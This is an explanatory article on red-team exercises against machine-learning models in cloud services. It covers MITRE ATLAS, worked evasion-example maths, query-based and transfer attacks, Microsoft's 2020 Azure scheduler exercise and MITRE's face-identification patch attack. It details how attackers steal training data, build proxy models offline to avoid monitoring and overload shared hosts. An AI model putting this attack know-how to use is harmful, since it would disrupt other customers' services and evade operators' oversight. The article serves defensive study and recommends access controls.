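# Red-team exercises that combine conventional intrusion with attacks on machine-learning models in cloud services

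## Intrusion techniques, evasion examples and how one exercise uses both

A red-team exercise is an authorised attack on an organisation's own systems, or on those of a consenting party, to find weaknesses and test the defences. Most red teams use the methods of ordinary intruders. They log in with someone else's account, explore the network and copy data out (exfiltration). When the target is a cloud service that runs a machine-learning model, a team can also send the model inputs that cause it to make mistakes. A combined exercise uses both kinds of attack in one operation.

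Red-teaming comes from cybersecurity. MITRE, a US non-profit that maintains public catalogues of attack methods, published an interview in which Mikel Rodriguez, then a director of AI research there, described the practice as the work of an "ethical hacker" who exposes vulnerabilities to make a system stronger. He added that a red team has to work with real threats, because people who try to imagine every possible vulnerability never make progress.

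Many exercises leave out the break-in. Under an assumed breach, the team starts with access granted by the target's owner, such as an ordinary employee account, on the premise that a real attacker would get it sooner or later. Microsoft uses "Assume Breach" more broadly, as the name of the strategy behind its enterprise cloud. Its red team plays sophisticated adversaries against Office 365 and the Azure cloud platform to measure how well the company detects and responds to a breach. In a single exercise, assuming a breach saves the time the team would spend getting a password, but it limits what the owner learns. If the team copies a model, the owner learns that anyone with that kind of account could copy it, but not how hard it is to get such an account.

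### What an attacker can reach

In cloud AI services, providers put trained models on a cloud platform and consumers send those models their data (Luqman, Mahesh and Chattopadhyay, 2024, *Privacy and Security Implications of Cloud-Based AI Services*). *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, divides the system behind such a service into a training environment, where developers fit the model to data, and an operation environment, where an application uses the trained model to turn inputs from people, sensors or other software into outputs. The authors assume that data from operation flows back into later training.

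Accounts matter most to an intruder because their permissions determine what else the intruder can reach. An account's credentials may be a username and password or an API key, a secret string that a program presents instead of a password. According to MITRE ATLAS (2026), MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, stolen credentials can lead an intruder to more models and datasets, and sometimes let the intruder change those in development or production.

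Accounts can give access to the stored training data, the examples from which the model learned. Luqman and colleagues explain that cloud providers encrypt such data at rest, in transit and in use. Encryption at rest protects the data if somebody steals the physical storage, but it does much less against an intruder with a valid account, because the storage service normally decrypts a file for anyone who has permission to read it.

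The model file holds the numbers set during training, called parameters or weights. Anyone who copies the file and knows the architecture can run the model on another machine. According to MITRE ATLAS, the usual places to look for model files are software repositories, model repositories, object stores (bulk cloud storage) and container registries, which hold the packaged software that cloud services run.

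Any customer can send inputs to the running model and receive its outputs through the inference API, without breaking in. Some of these APIs return only a label, while others add a score, which makes a large difference to an attacker's work. People or programs then use the output to make decisions, such as whether to approve a payment or deliver an email to the inbox. Attackers usually care about the label only because it affects these decisions.

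### Evasion examples

Let *f* be a classifier that gives every input *x* a label *f*(*x*). Let *S*(*x*) be the set of inputs that the attacker may use in place of *x*, and *T* the set of labels that would suit the attacker, with *f*(*x*) outside *T*. An evasion example for *x* is then an input *x′* such that

*x′* ∈ *S*(*x*) and *f*(*x′*) ∈ *T*.

If the attacker wants one particular label, the attack is targeted and *T* contains only that label. If the attacker would accept any change of label, *T* contains every label except *f*(*x*).

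Most of the difficulty is in choosing *S*(*x*). Researchers often let each feature of the input change by at most a small amount ε, so that |*x′ᵢ* − *xᵢ*| ≤ ε for every *i*. According to the MITRE ATLAS entry on adversarial data, changes are typically limited in size or location so that a human observer won't notice them, but perceptibility does not always matter. The right *S*(*x*) depends on what the attacker has to preserve. A malware author needs a program that still runs, and a spammer needs a message that people can still read. An exercise with an unrealistic *S*(*x*) shows little about the service.

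A small linear classifier shows the mechanism. Suppose that a payment service scores each payment on four features, all scaled from 0 to 1: the size of the payment, the age of the account, the number of recent payments and the payer's history with the recipient. The score is

*s*(*x*) = 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 3*x*₃ − 2*x*₄ − 0.5,

and the service blocks the payment if the score is above zero. For the payment *x* = (0.6, 0.3, 0.5, 0.4) the score is 1.2 − 0.3 + 1.5 − 0.8 − 0.5 = 1.1, and the service blocks it.

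If the attacker can change each feature by up to 0.15, the best attack lowers every feature with a positive weight and raises every feature with a negative one by that amount, which gives *x′* = (0.45, 0.45, 0.35, 0.55). The score becomes 0.90 − 0.45 + 1.05 − 1.10 − 0.50 = −0.10, and the payment goes through. With a limit of ε per feature, the attacker can lower the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, here 8ε, so the attack works once ε reaches 1.1/8 = 0.1375.

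The direction of the changes matters far more than their size. If the attacker randomly moved each feature up or down by 0.15, only one of the sixteen possible results would get the payment through. The next best result would leave the score at 0.2. The gap between coordinated and random changes widens with the number of features. For a classifier with a hundred features, weights of +1 or −1 and the same starting score of 1.1, a coordinated change of 0.011 per feature is enough to flip the classification. Random changes of that size typically move the score by about 0.11, a tenth of what the attacker needs. This is partly why an image, with its many thousands of pixel values, can get a wrong label after a change that nobody notices.

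### Searching with and without the model

The attacker in this example read the weights and so had white-box access, meaning the ability to see the model's internals. A neural network has no single weight per input feature, but anyone who holds the weights file can compute the slope of the score with respect to each feature and, near *x*, use those slopes in place of weights. The slopes change with the input, so the attacker changes the input slightly, recomputes the slopes and repeats, staying within *S*(*x*). MITRE ATLAS rates examples made this way as the most effective against the target model.

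With black-box access, the attacker sees only the model's outputs and has to work out the slopes from them. If the payment service returned its score, five queries would be enough. The attacker sends *x*, then four copies that each differ in one feature. If raising *x*₁ by 0.1 takes the score from 1.1 to 1.3, its weight must be 2, and the other weights can be found the same way. If the service returned only "allow" or "block", the attacker would look for points where the answer flips. Halving the interval between a blocked and an allowed payment ten times locates one such point to about a thousandth of the interval. Four points found along different lines determine the whole boundary, so the attack takes about forty queries. Real models have far more features and curved boundaries, so they require more queries. According to MITRE ATLAS, black-box search requires much less access, but it is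 generally less effective and takes more queries, possibly through an API that the victim is monitoring.

Instead of searching for an evasion example through queries to the real service, an attacker can train or obtain a proxy model that behaves like the target, run the white-box search on the proxy, and send the result to the service. Security researchers call this a transfer attack. The attacker may build the proxy from data and model designs gathered from the target or its surroundings, replicate the target by querying its API many times and using the answers as training labels, or use an off-the-shelf model.

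Suppose the attacker's proxy in the payment example has the score 1.6*x*₁ − 0.7*x*₂ + 3.4*x*₃ − 1.5*x*₄ − 0.8. Every number in it is wrong, but every weight has the right sign, so the search on the proxy produces the same *x′* as before. The attack transfers because this input gets past both the proxy (score −0.03) and the real classifier (−0.10). Now suppose the proxy also has the wrong sign on account age. The attacker moves that feature the wrong way, the real score stops at 0.2, and the service still blocks the payment. Raising the limit on the change from 0.15 to 0.2 makes the attack work even with this proxy, because the real score falls to −0.1. A larger change can thus make up for a poorer proxy, but the input then differs more from the original.

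### ATT&CK and ATLAS

Red teams describe their conventional steps using ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of what intruders do in computer networks and cloud accounts. A tactic is the attacker's aim at one stage, such as initial access. A technique is a way of achieving that aim, such as using a valid account, whose login the attacker has stolen, guessed or, in an exercise, received from the owner. Each entry has a number, so "T1078" means Valid Accounts in any report. Version 20, dated 13 October 2026, contains 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for enterprise systems, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026).

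ATLAS is the companion catalogue to ATT&CK for AI systems. MITRE's *ATLAS*, a short description of the project, calls its tactics and techniques complementary to those in ATT&CK and cites real-world observations, demonstrations by red teams and security groups, and academic research as evidence for them. The 2026.07 release has sixteen tactics, fourteen of which refer to an ATT&CK tactic.

| ATLAS tactic | ATT&CK tactic to which it refers |
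|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | TA0043 |
| Resource Development | TA0042 |
| Initial Access | TA0001 |
| AI Model Access | none |
| Execution | TA0002 |
| Persistence | TA0003 |
| Privilege Escalation | TA0004 |
| Defense Evasion | TA0005 |
| Credential Access | TA0006 |
| Discovery | TA0007 |
| Lateral Movement | TA0008 |
| Collection | TA0009 |
| AI Attack Staging | none |
| Command and Control | TA0011 |
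| Exfiltration | TA0010 |
| Impact | TA0040 |

The AI Model Access tactic covers any level of access to a model, from full knowledge of its internals to influence over the physical place where its sensors collect data. ATT&CK has no equivalent because its tactics describe an intrusion into a network. A paying API customer may be gathering what an attack on the model requires by sending it queries, without breaking into any network.

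AI Attack Staging covers preparing an attack on a particular model by training a proxy, poisoning the target (corrupting it or its training data) or crafting adversarial inputs. ATT&CK's Resource Development tactic covers preparation outside the victim's network, such as renting servers or obtaining tools, but ATT&CK has no stage at which the attacker works on a copy of the victim's trained model. Among individual techniques, the ATLAS entry for Valid Accounts refers to ATT&CK's T1078, but the entries for creating a proxy, crafting adversarial data and verifying an attack have no ATT&CK reference.

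One of the fourteen references has changed in meaning since MITRE wrote it. The version 19 release notes in MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026) record that MITRE split Defense Evasion into two tactics, Stealth and Defense Impairment, in April 2026. *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28*, by the security vendor D3 Security, explains that Stealth kept the old number, TA0005. ATLAS still has a tactic called Defense Evasion, but its reference now leads to the narrower Stealth, and no ATLAS tactic refers to Defense Impairment. Anyone who uses ATT&CK numbers to compare an exercise from 2020 with one from late 2026 has to allow for this change.

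ATLAS began in October 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which Microsoft and MITRE released with eleven other organisations, including IBM, NVIDIA, Bosch and Airbus. In its announcement, Microsoft cited a survey in which 25 of 28 businesses lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. It aimed the matrix at security analysts, who already knew the layout of ATT&CK. In a draft from September 2020, MITRE (2020) printed techniques specific to machine learning in orange and those taken directly from ATT&CK in white.

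The site atlas.mitre.org opened in June 2021 with 16 tactics, 30 techniques and 13 case studies (MITRE ATLAS, 2021). By September 2025 it had 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 33 case studies (MITRE ATLAS, *Updates*, 2025), and that October MITRE added Lateral Movement, bringing the tactics back to 16. MITRE has since moved to monthly releases. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) credits one industry project with helping to add or revise more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. Much of that work concerned language models and AI agents. Evasion belongs to the older part of the catalogue, and in the 2026.07 release the entries on crafting adversarial data apply only to "predictive AI", meaning models that classify or score.

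Since September 2025 every technique has also carried a grade for the evidence behind it. "Feasible" means that researchers have shown that it works in a research or academic setting, "Demonstrated" that a red team or similar group has made it work on a realistic system, and "Realized" that a real attacker has used it. In the 2026.07 release, Valid Accounts, exfiltration by ordinary cyber means and altering an input by hand to get it past a model are all Realized. White-box optimisation, black-box transfer, proxy models, offline verification and full access to a model are Demonstrated. The intrusion half of a combined exercise thus copies what real attackers have done, while the evidence for the more mathematical half still comes from exercises and research. This fits a remark by Charles Clancy, then MITRE's chief futurist, in the same interview as Rodriguez, that AI is typically not the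 first avenue for adversaries.

### Why one operation combines the two

Real attackers on machine-learning systems may use conventional techniques, adversarial machine learning or both, according to the 2020 project page for MITRE's *Adversarial ML Threat Matrix*. Microsoft had found that attackers mix phishing and lateral movement (spreading from one compromised system to others) with attacks on the model, and that stealing a model is usually a step towards evading it. TechTalks' *The security threat of adversarial machine learning is real* (2020) reported that Microsoft's own testers worked in that order in an exercise against an Azure service, moving from a valid account to the model and its training data and then to the API.

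In the payment example, an outsider who sees only "allow" or "block" needs about forty queries to locate the boundary, and a large model may require too many queries for this to be practical. An intruder who has copied the model file needs no queries. An intruder who has copied only the training data has to train a proxy, but a proxy trained on the target's own data will probably get most of the signs right, which is close to having white-box access.

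Working offline also helps the attacker avoid detection. Each query to an API can leave an entry in the owner's logs, and a monitor can detect the pattern in thousands of near-identical inputs. On an offline copy of the model, the attacker can try any number of inputs without the owner seeing them. For this reason, MITRE ATLAS notes that staging techniques are difficult to mitigate when attackers carry them out offline. The attacker may then send the online service only a single input that looks ordinary.

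An intruder who is already inside may still use evasion, even though changing the model or the decision directly looks simpler. The main reason is that evasion requires only read access to the files, whereas tampering requires write access, which fewer accounts have. Tampering also leaves an altered file for the owner to find.

The intrusion leaves traces such as a login, unusual reads from storage and a large outbound transfer. The owner's best chance of catching a combined attack is therefore to spot these in the account and storage logs before the attacker has copied the model. Resetting the password afterwards closes the account, but the attacker still has the copy. Retraining the model may make the attacker's prepared examples fail, but a new version trained on much the same data will resemble the old one, so the attacker can use the stolen copy as a proxy to develop new examples.

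## Microsoft's exercise against an Azure service that assigns hardware

In 2020 a Microsoft red team set out to disrupt an internal Azure service. The team logged in with a valid account, copied files and then used evasion examples against the service's model. MITRE lists the operation in ATLAS as case AML.CS0010, "Microsoft Azure Service Disruption". The entry has a two-sentence summary and eight one-sentence steps, with no references. MITRE does not name the service or explain what its model predicted.

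Hyrum Anderson, then principal architect of Microsoft's Azure Trustworthy Machine Learning group, filled in much of this in a February 2021 talk about what was very probably the same exercise. He explained what the model did and showed how fooling it could lead to an outage. His account differs from MITRE's on several points, including how the team got a copy of the model.

### The eight steps in ATLAS

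MITRE gives the steps in order and assigns an ATLAS technique to each.

| Step | What the team did | ATLAS technique | Type of step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gathered information about the target model | Search Open Technical Databases | Conventional |
| 2 | Entered the network with a valid account | Valid Accounts | Conventional |
| 3 | Found the model file and the training data | AI Artifact Collection | Conventional method, AI files |
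| 4 | Copied the model and data out | Exfiltration via Cyber Means | Conventional |
| 5 | Crafted evasion examples offline | White-Box Optimization | Attack on the model |
| 6 | Reached the running model through an exposed API | AI Model Inference API Access | Access to the model |
| 7 | Sent the examples to the API to check that they worked | Verify Attack | Attack on the model |
| 8 | Replayed the examples and achieved the goal | Evade AI Model | Attack on the model |

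MITRE classifies the reconnaissance under a technique that covers published research and technical documents. An outsider can learn a fair amount about Azure from such sources. For instance, *Prediction-Based Power Oversubscription in Cloud Platforms* (2020) tests adding calls to a machine-learning system to Azure's scheduler, the software that decides which physical machine runs each job. There is no sign that the team used this paper or attacked that scheduler. As Microsoft employees, they could also have read internal documents.

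In the first half of the exercise, the team used a valid account to enter the network, where they found the model file and what MITRE calls the "necessary" training data. Any intruder looks through storage for useful files, but MITRE treats this search as an AI-specific technique because of what the files were. MITRE says only that the exfiltration was by "traditional means", without giving the volume or destination or saying whether anyone at Microsoft noticed.

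With the model on their own machines, the team could use its internals to search for evasion examples. An early version of the case, on the *Case Studies Page* of the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, describes this search as methodical. The training data would also have helped by providing examples of normal inputs as realistic starting points for the search.

In the last two steps, the team sent the same inputs to the production service, first to test them and then to carry out the attack. The team tested them because inputs that work on an offline copy may fail on the running system, which may use a newer version of the model or prepare its inputs differently. MITRE notes that such a test may be hard to detect, since it takes few queries.

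In the list of steps, all the conventional intrusion comes before the attacks on the model, although MITRE's summary describes the two as "interleaved". After the exfiltration, the team needs nothing from the network except the API.

### Anderson's account of the attack

Anderson spoke on 2 February 2021 at Enigma, a conference of the computing association USENIX. In the abstract of his talk, *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (2021), Anderson complained that researchers had written more than 2,300 papers on attacking machine learning in six years, yet their tools and techniques often did not meet the needs of businesses. The most detailed report of the talk is Dark Reading's *Microsoft Says It's Time to Attack Your Machine-Learning Models* (2021). In it, Anderson gives the example of two nearly identical pictures of a tabby cat that a model labels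 differently. He said that security staff who spend their days on phishing, software updates and leaked cloud credentials wonder how the example relates to their work.

The exercise targeted a web portal where people requested computing resources, and the model behind it. Users could request a virtual machine, which is software that behaves like a complete computer, or a container, a lighter package that runs an application in isolation. Many virtual machines and containers can share one physical machine, called the host. The model automatically assigned each new one to a host.

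The team started with credentials for the service. Anderson justified this assumed breach by arguing that attackers can get a login through phishing or an employee's reused password. Once inside, the team found that anyone could read the model's training data and key parts of the process that collected it. Dark Reading does not explain why the collection process mattered, but the team presumably learned from it how the service turned raw records into the features that the model used.

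The team used these materials to train its own version of the model. Anderson called it a "poor man's" model and said it was probably not identical to the one in production. It was good enough for devising and testing an attack offline. The team wanted to work offline because it did not know what logging, monitoring or auditing Microsoft had attached to the deployed model.

The offline work produced a set of resource requests that would lead the model to put too much on one host. The team built these requests into a container image, the file from which a cloud service starts a container. They then logged in through a different account and provisioned the resources. Dark Reading gives no reason for the change of account. One obvious benefit is that an investigator examining the account behind the strange requests would find no sign that it had read the training data.

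Besides the requests, the attack needed a workload that used a lot of processor time and memory, because the host would run normally if the attacker's machines sat idle, however wrong the model's predictions about them were. Anderson said that running this workload on the overcommitted host would cause a denial of service to the other containers there.

The attack fits the earlier definition of an evasion example. The input *x* is a resource request, and the output *f*(*x*) is a placement on a host. *S*(*x*) contains the requests that the portal accepts and that still entitle the attacker to enough resources to do damage. *T* contains the placements that overload a host.

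### How a wrong prediction overloads a host

Cloud operators routinely oversubscribe their hardware. Wang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-aware Adaptive Virtual CPU Oversubscription in Microsoft Cloud*, define this as offering more virtual resources, such as processor cores, than the physical machines contain. The practice uses capacity that would otherwise sit idle, because most customers use less than they request, but a host can become overloaded if all its virtual machines are busy at once. Three years after Anderson's talk, Wang and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, wrote that designing a policy to balance this benefit and risk was largely an unsolved problem.

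This invented example is much simpler than a real scheduler. The host has 40 cores, like the Azure servers in *Prediction-Based Power Oversubscription in Cloud Platforms*, and 160 GB of memory. It already runs six containers. For each container, the customer asked for 8 cores and 32 GB, but the container uses only 4 cores and 16 GB. The operator has therefore promised 48 cores and 192 GB, more than the host has, but the containers use only 24 cores and 96 GB.

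For each container *i*, a model predicts the use *û*ᵢ, while the actual use is *u*ᵢ. The scheduler adds a container to a host with capacity *C* only if

Σ *û*ᵢ ≤ 0.9*C*,

which here means at most 36 cores and 144 GB. The host is overloaded if

Σ *u*ᵢ > *C*.

The scheduler checks the first condition, but the customers suffer if the second one comes true.

Suppose first that someone requests containers that will use everything they ask for, and that the model correctly predicts 8 cores and 32 GB for each. The host accepts one, which brings the predicted total to 32 cores and 128 GB. A second would bring it to 40 cores and 160 GB, over the limit, so the scheduler sends it elsewhere and the host is not overloaded.

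Suppose an attacker has found, on a replica of the model, a type of request for which the model predicts only 1 core and 4 GB. Perhaps the similar requests in the training data all came from small jobs that were mostly idle. The attacker submits eight of these requests, each still asking for 8 cores and 32 GB. The predicted total is 24 + 8 = 32 cores and 96 + 32 = 128 GB, so the scheduler puts all eight on the host. The attacker then makes every container use all the cores and memory it requested. The demand is now 24 + 64 = 88 cores and 96 + 256 = 352 GB, on a host with 40 cores and 160 GB.

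The effect on the neighbours depends on how the host shares its resources. If it divides processor time equally, each of the fourteen containers gets about 2.9 cores, so the neighbours, which need 4, run at roughly 71% of their normal speed. Equal sharing prevents any slowdown until a fifth hostile container is added, because with four there would be ten containers in all, each getting exactly 4 cores.

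A memory shortage is worse than a processor shortage, because a host can give each program a little less processor time but cannot ration memory in the same way. The eight hostile containers exhaust the 64 GB of free memory once each has taken 8 GB, a quarter of what it requested. The host must then refuse further requests for memory, move data to disk, which slows everything down, or stop a process. If that process belongs to another customer, the prediction error causes an outage for them. On a platform that never oversubscribes memory, the attacker could cause only the slowdown from the processor shortage.

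The 10% reserve is enough for ordinary prediction errors. If the model were wrong by about one core for each of the fourteen containers, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, the errors would mostly cancel and would typically add up to about 3.7 cores. The host has 8 cores to spare above the predicted 32. The attacker's errors exceed that because they are coordinated, as in the payment example. Each is 7 cores, and they are all in the same direction and on one host, so they add up to 56.

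Without the attack on the model, an attacker with a valid account could still start many demanding containers, but the scheduler would spread them over hosts that had room. Anderson's team wanted requests that would guarantee an oversubscribed host. Nothing Anderson described would let the attacker choose the victims, so the outage affects whoever is on the same machine.

### Differences between the accounts

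The accounts differ most on how the team obtained a model to work with. MITRE says the team found the model file and copied it out, while Anderson says it read the training data and built an imperfect replica. MITRE classifies the attack as white-box optimisation, which fits a stolen model file, but an attack developed on a replica is a transfer attack.

Anderson's version deserves more weight because he took part in the work and Dark Reading quotes him directly on the replica. It would be odd for him to say that his copy was probably not identical to the production model if he had the production model's file. The team may have had both and Anderson left out the file, or the case summary may use "model file" loosely for the parts of the pipeline that the team could read. Restricting access to the model file would have stopped the attack, or at least made it harder, if the team stole the file,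 but it would have made no difference if the team built a replica from readable data.

The exfiltration step is also less certain than the table suggests. It does not appear in the four-sentence description on the *Case Studies Page*, in which the team did reconnaissance, used a valid account to find the model file and training data, searched offline for adversarial examples, and replayed them through an exposed API. The page's closing remark lists "finding Valid account, and Executing code via an API" as the conventional techniques. The current ATLAS summary has "exfiltrating data" in place of the part about executing code.

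The older wording may not have been exact either, because the same phrase about valid accounts and executing code appears two entries later on that page, in the description of a different exercise by MITRE. Somebody probably copied it from one entry to the other. Exfiltration in some form is still likely, since the team could hardly have trained a model offline without copying the data somewhere. Anderson may have been describing something as simple as downloading files that every user was allowed to read.

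The accounts also disagree about how the team reached the running model. MITRE describes an exposed API through which the team tested its examples and then replayed them. Anderson describes a portal with the model making decisions behind it, and he mentions no test of the examples against the deployed model before the attack. Both could be describing the same thing if the portal took its requests through an API, and ATLAS counts both as AI Model Access. But the difference affects how much an attacker learns. A model's own API would return its prediction, whereas a portal might return only a running container, and the attacker would have to work out from its behaviour which host it was on and who else was using that host.

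The team aimed to disrupt the service, and MITRE's title for the case includes the word "disruption", but MITRE classifies the last step under Evade AI Model. That technique mainly covers preventing a model from correctly identifying what is in its input, as when malware gets past a detector. ATLAS also has an entry called Denial of AI Service, which covers flooding an AI system with requests or giving it inputs that take a great deal of computing. Anderson's attack does not fit that entry, because the placement model kept answering requests promptly and the overload fell on other people's containers. Evasion is a reasonable label for how the team fooled the model, but none of the eight techniques covers the outage, so anyone who searches ATLAS by technique for attacks that took services down will miss this case.

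How far the team went on live systems is less clear. MITRE states that the team submitted its examples to the production system and that the replay "accomplished their goals". Dark Reading reports that the team found the examples that over-taxed the system by testing its own offline version, but also that the team logged in through another account and provisioned cloud resources, which sounds like work on a live system. Anderson describes the final stage conditionally, saying the team "could" load virtual machines with demanding work, which "would" cause a denial of service.

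There is fairly good evidence that the team fooled the model, though in Anderson's account some of it comes from the replica. There is much weaker evidence that any real neighbour lost service. A red team has good reason not to cause an outage, since the neighbours never agreed to take part. But whether a predicted outage would really happen depends on things that a replica of the model cannot test, such as how the host divides its processor time and whether it limits each container.

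### Whether the accounts describe one exercise

No source states outright that Anderson's talk and AML.CS0010 are about the same exercise. The case has no references in ATLAS, and the *Case Studies Page* gives its source as "None". The evidence that they are the same is circumstantial, though most of it is good.

The *Case Studies Page* credits the exercise to the Azure Red Team and the Azure Trustworthy ML team. Anderson worked on the Trustworthy ML team. In a June episode of the Security Unlocked podcast, *A Day in the Life of a Microsoft Principal Architect* (2021), he said he had joined the Azure red team on an engagement when he started at the company, and that parts of it had become public. The page credits the only other Microsoft exercise it listed, an attack on an image model, to the Azure Red Team alone.

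The dates fit too. In the podcast Anderson said that he had joined about a year and a half earlier, around the end of 2019. MITRE's data file dates the case to 1 January 2020 but marks the date as accurate only to the year. The case was in the catalogue by October 2020, so the exercise probably took place in the first ten months of that year. Dark Reading also refers readers to a Microsoft page on GitHub for more about the attack. This may well be the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, but the article does not name the page.

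The two accounts very likely describe one exercise. Both involve an internal Azure service, a valid account, readable training data, offline preparation and the aim of disruption, and this combination is unlikely to have come up twice within a year in such a small group. The accounts differ on the model file, the API and the exfiltration, but differences of this size are common when one account is a few lines in a catalogue and the other is a journalist's summary of a talk. The entry in AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, adds no support because it repeats MITRE's summary.

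### The people who carried it out

MITRE names the Microsoft AI Red Team as the actor. Microsoft dates the team's founding to 2018, and *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) adds that it first focused on traditional security vulnerabilities and on evasion attacks against classical machine-learning models. Anderson's description is more modest than the team's name, which suggests a dedicated group with both sets of skills.

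He told Security Unlocked that in the early days he was the red team, at least on the machine-learning side. He was "a one trick pony" who joined experienced Azure red teamers and told them what a machine-learning model would look like if they came across one. Two of them, whom he called Kathy and Susie, found models. He then worked out how to break the model, and they completed the operation.

The exercise did not require the red teamers to know how to build an evasion example, or Anderson, who described himself as a relative newcomer to security, to know how to move through a corporate network. The critical step was the handover, when people who were good at finding files had to recognise that some training data was worth taking. A conventional red team repeating the exercise without a machine-learning specialist could gain the same access and overlook that data.

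The arrangement had changed by June 2021, when Anderson was describing a more robust team under Will Pearce, who understood both sides and could run a whole engagement alone. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar founded the AI Red Team, officially in 2018, but recalled in the podcast Afternoon Cyber Tea's *AI* (2023) that he was still putting it together and promoting the idea in 2019. Foresight Institute's short biography *Hyrum Anderson* credits Anderson with organising the team and overseeing its first exercises on production AI systems. MITRE's "Microsoft AI Red Team" may therefore be a later name for what was then one specialist on loan to an established security team.

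### Lessons and fixes

Anderson's main lesson was that ordinary measures such as access control and permissions are still the most important protection for machine-learning systems. His account supports this fairly directly, because the replica depended on training data that anyone could read. If the owners had restricted that data to the people and programs that needed it, the team would have had to learn about the model by submitting requests and watching where the containers ended up. That is possible but slow, and every attempt goes through a portal that can log it.

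Access control makes such an attack harder to develop by protecting information about the model, but it cannot remove the model's weakness. The attack itself needed only permission to request resources, which the portal has to give its users. An attacker who had learned about the model in some other way, for example from a former employee, would have met no further barrier.

Anderson also argued that models inside a company are "not safe by default", and that believing otherwise is security by obscurity, meaning reliance on the attacker's ignorance. Even when outsiders cannot reach a model directly, he said, an attacker can find a path to it and cause effects downstream. The placement model had no security role, which made it a less obvious target than the spam filter or the malware detector, yet its mistakes could take down other people's software. In the abstract of his talk, Anderson described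 the security of models outside the security field as close to zero.

Siva Kumar made a related but stronger claim in the Afternoon Cyber Tea episode. He called it a faulty assumption that keeping a model internal gives the defender an advantage, because attackers need to know virtually nothing about a model's internals to attack it. The Azure exercise only partly supports this, because Anderson's team had a login and the training data. The team built a replica to avoid experimenting on the real model. The exercise does show that hiding a model from the outside world gives little protection against someone already inside.

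Microsoft usually fixes a software flaw with a patch, but Anderson told Security Unlocked that defining a patch for a machine-learning model is a "really gnarly issue." Researchers have proposed methods, and some work well in some cases, but each has problems. This is a reason to put some of the protection outside the model.

According to Dark Reading, Anderson recommended that data-science teams protect both their data and their models, and that they add sanity checks, such as checking that the model is not over-provisioning resources. In the invented example, the operator could set a fixed limit of 60 promised cores per host, one and a half times its real capacity, whatever the model predicts. The six original containers account for 48. One hostile container brings the total to 56, so the scheduler has to place the second one on another host. Even if the first hostile container uses all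 8 of its cores, total demand is 24 + 8 = 32 cores, which is within the host's capacity of 40.

The rule works because it depends on the resources customers request, which the scheduler knows, rather than on the model's prediction of what they will use. Some risk remains, since the six original customers could still demand their full 48 cores on the same day. The rule also costs money because an operator would need more hosts for the same customers, which oversubscription is meant to avoid. If the new requests had come from honest customers whose containers used 1 core and 4 GB each, the original rule would have accepted twelve of them, while the new one accepts one. Neither MITRE nor Dark Reading reports which checks, if any, Microsoft added to the service afterwards.

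## MITRE's exercise against a commercial face identification service

In an exercise that MITRE also dates to 2020, its own AI red team attacked a commercial face identification service. The team's login gave it very little access, whereas Microsoft's team had started with a login inside the company it was attacking. As far as the ATLAS entry shows, MITRE's team could send the service pictures and read the results, but it never saw the model file or the training data. It trained a proxy model, used it to design a patch, printed the patch and put it in front of a camera. The service then returned an identity that the team had chosen.

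Face identification finds which person on a list a face belongs to. Face verification, which banks use to check new customers, only tests whether a face belongs to one particular person.

### Ten steps and one login

The operation is case AML.CS0012, "Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures". The entry has a two-sentence summary, ten one-sentence steps and no references. The last column of the table is inferred from what each step involves.

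| Step | What the team did | ATLAS technique | Contact with the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gathered information about the target model | Search Open Technical Databases | None |
| 2 | Entered the service through a valid account | Valid Accounts | Login |
| 3 | Reached the inference API | AI Model Inference API Access | Login |
| 4 | Listed the identities the model knows by querying it | Discover AI Model Ontology | Queries |
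| 5 | Acquired representative open data | Datasets | None |
| 6 | Developed a proxy model with that data | Create Proxy AI Model | None |
| 7 | Optimised a patch on the proxy | White-Box Optimization | None |
| 8 | Printed the patch | Physical Countermeasures | None |
| 9 | Placed it in the physical environment | Physical Environment Access | Through the camera |
| 10 | Caused targeted misclassifications | Evade AI Model | Through the camera |

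A model's ontology is the set of labels it can return, which for face identification is a list of people. The team's attack was targeted, so it needed the list to know which labels it could aim for. MITRE says only that the team got the list by querying the API, which could take one request if the API has a function that returns the list, or many if it doesn't. For example, suppose the service knows 100 people and returns the closest match for any photo, and that strangers' faces are matched evenly across the 100. The team would then need about 519 photos, on average, to see every name at least once.

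The list of identities probably also guided the next step, gathering open data. Most face recognition models turn a picture into a string of numbers and compare it with the numbers stored for each known person. To make a face pass for someone on the list, the team would have needed pictures of that person, which may be why it listed the identities first. Pictures would have been easy to find for public figures and much harder to find for a client's employees, but MITRE does not say who the people were.

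The account therefore gave the team legitimate query access and a list of names, but not the model file, which would have made the proxy unnecessary. It may not have supplied training labels either, since ATLAS has a separate technique for training a proxy on the target model's outputs and MITRE did not use it here.

MITRE does not explain how the team got the account either. The team may have found someone's password or simply signed up as a customer. The summary, like the early description of Microsoft's exercise, lists "executing code via an API" among the traditional techniques. But none of the ten steps belongs to the Execution tactic, and sending a photo to an API does not run any of the attacker's code. The conventional half of the exercise therefore consists of one login, which any paying customer might have had. This is worse for the vendor than a break-in in one respect, because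 there is no intrusion to detect.

The label on step 7 is also doubtful. This was a transfer attack, like an attack built on Microsoft's replica, and ATLAS has a technique for that called Black-Box Transfer. Anyone who counts ATLAS cases to see how often attackers need a model's internals will wrongly include this among the cases where they did.

### Why a printed patch needs a different method

The team designed the patch with expectation over transformation. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced this method because ordinary evasion examples often stop working when the viewing angle, lighting or camera noise changes.

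An attacker who sends an image file to an API knows what the model will receive, apart from any resizing or compression on the way. It is therefore enough to optimise one image. If *P*(*y* | *x′*) is the probability that the model gives to the target label *y*, the attacker looks for the *x′* that maximises

log *P*(*y* | *x′*), with *x′* within ε of *x*.

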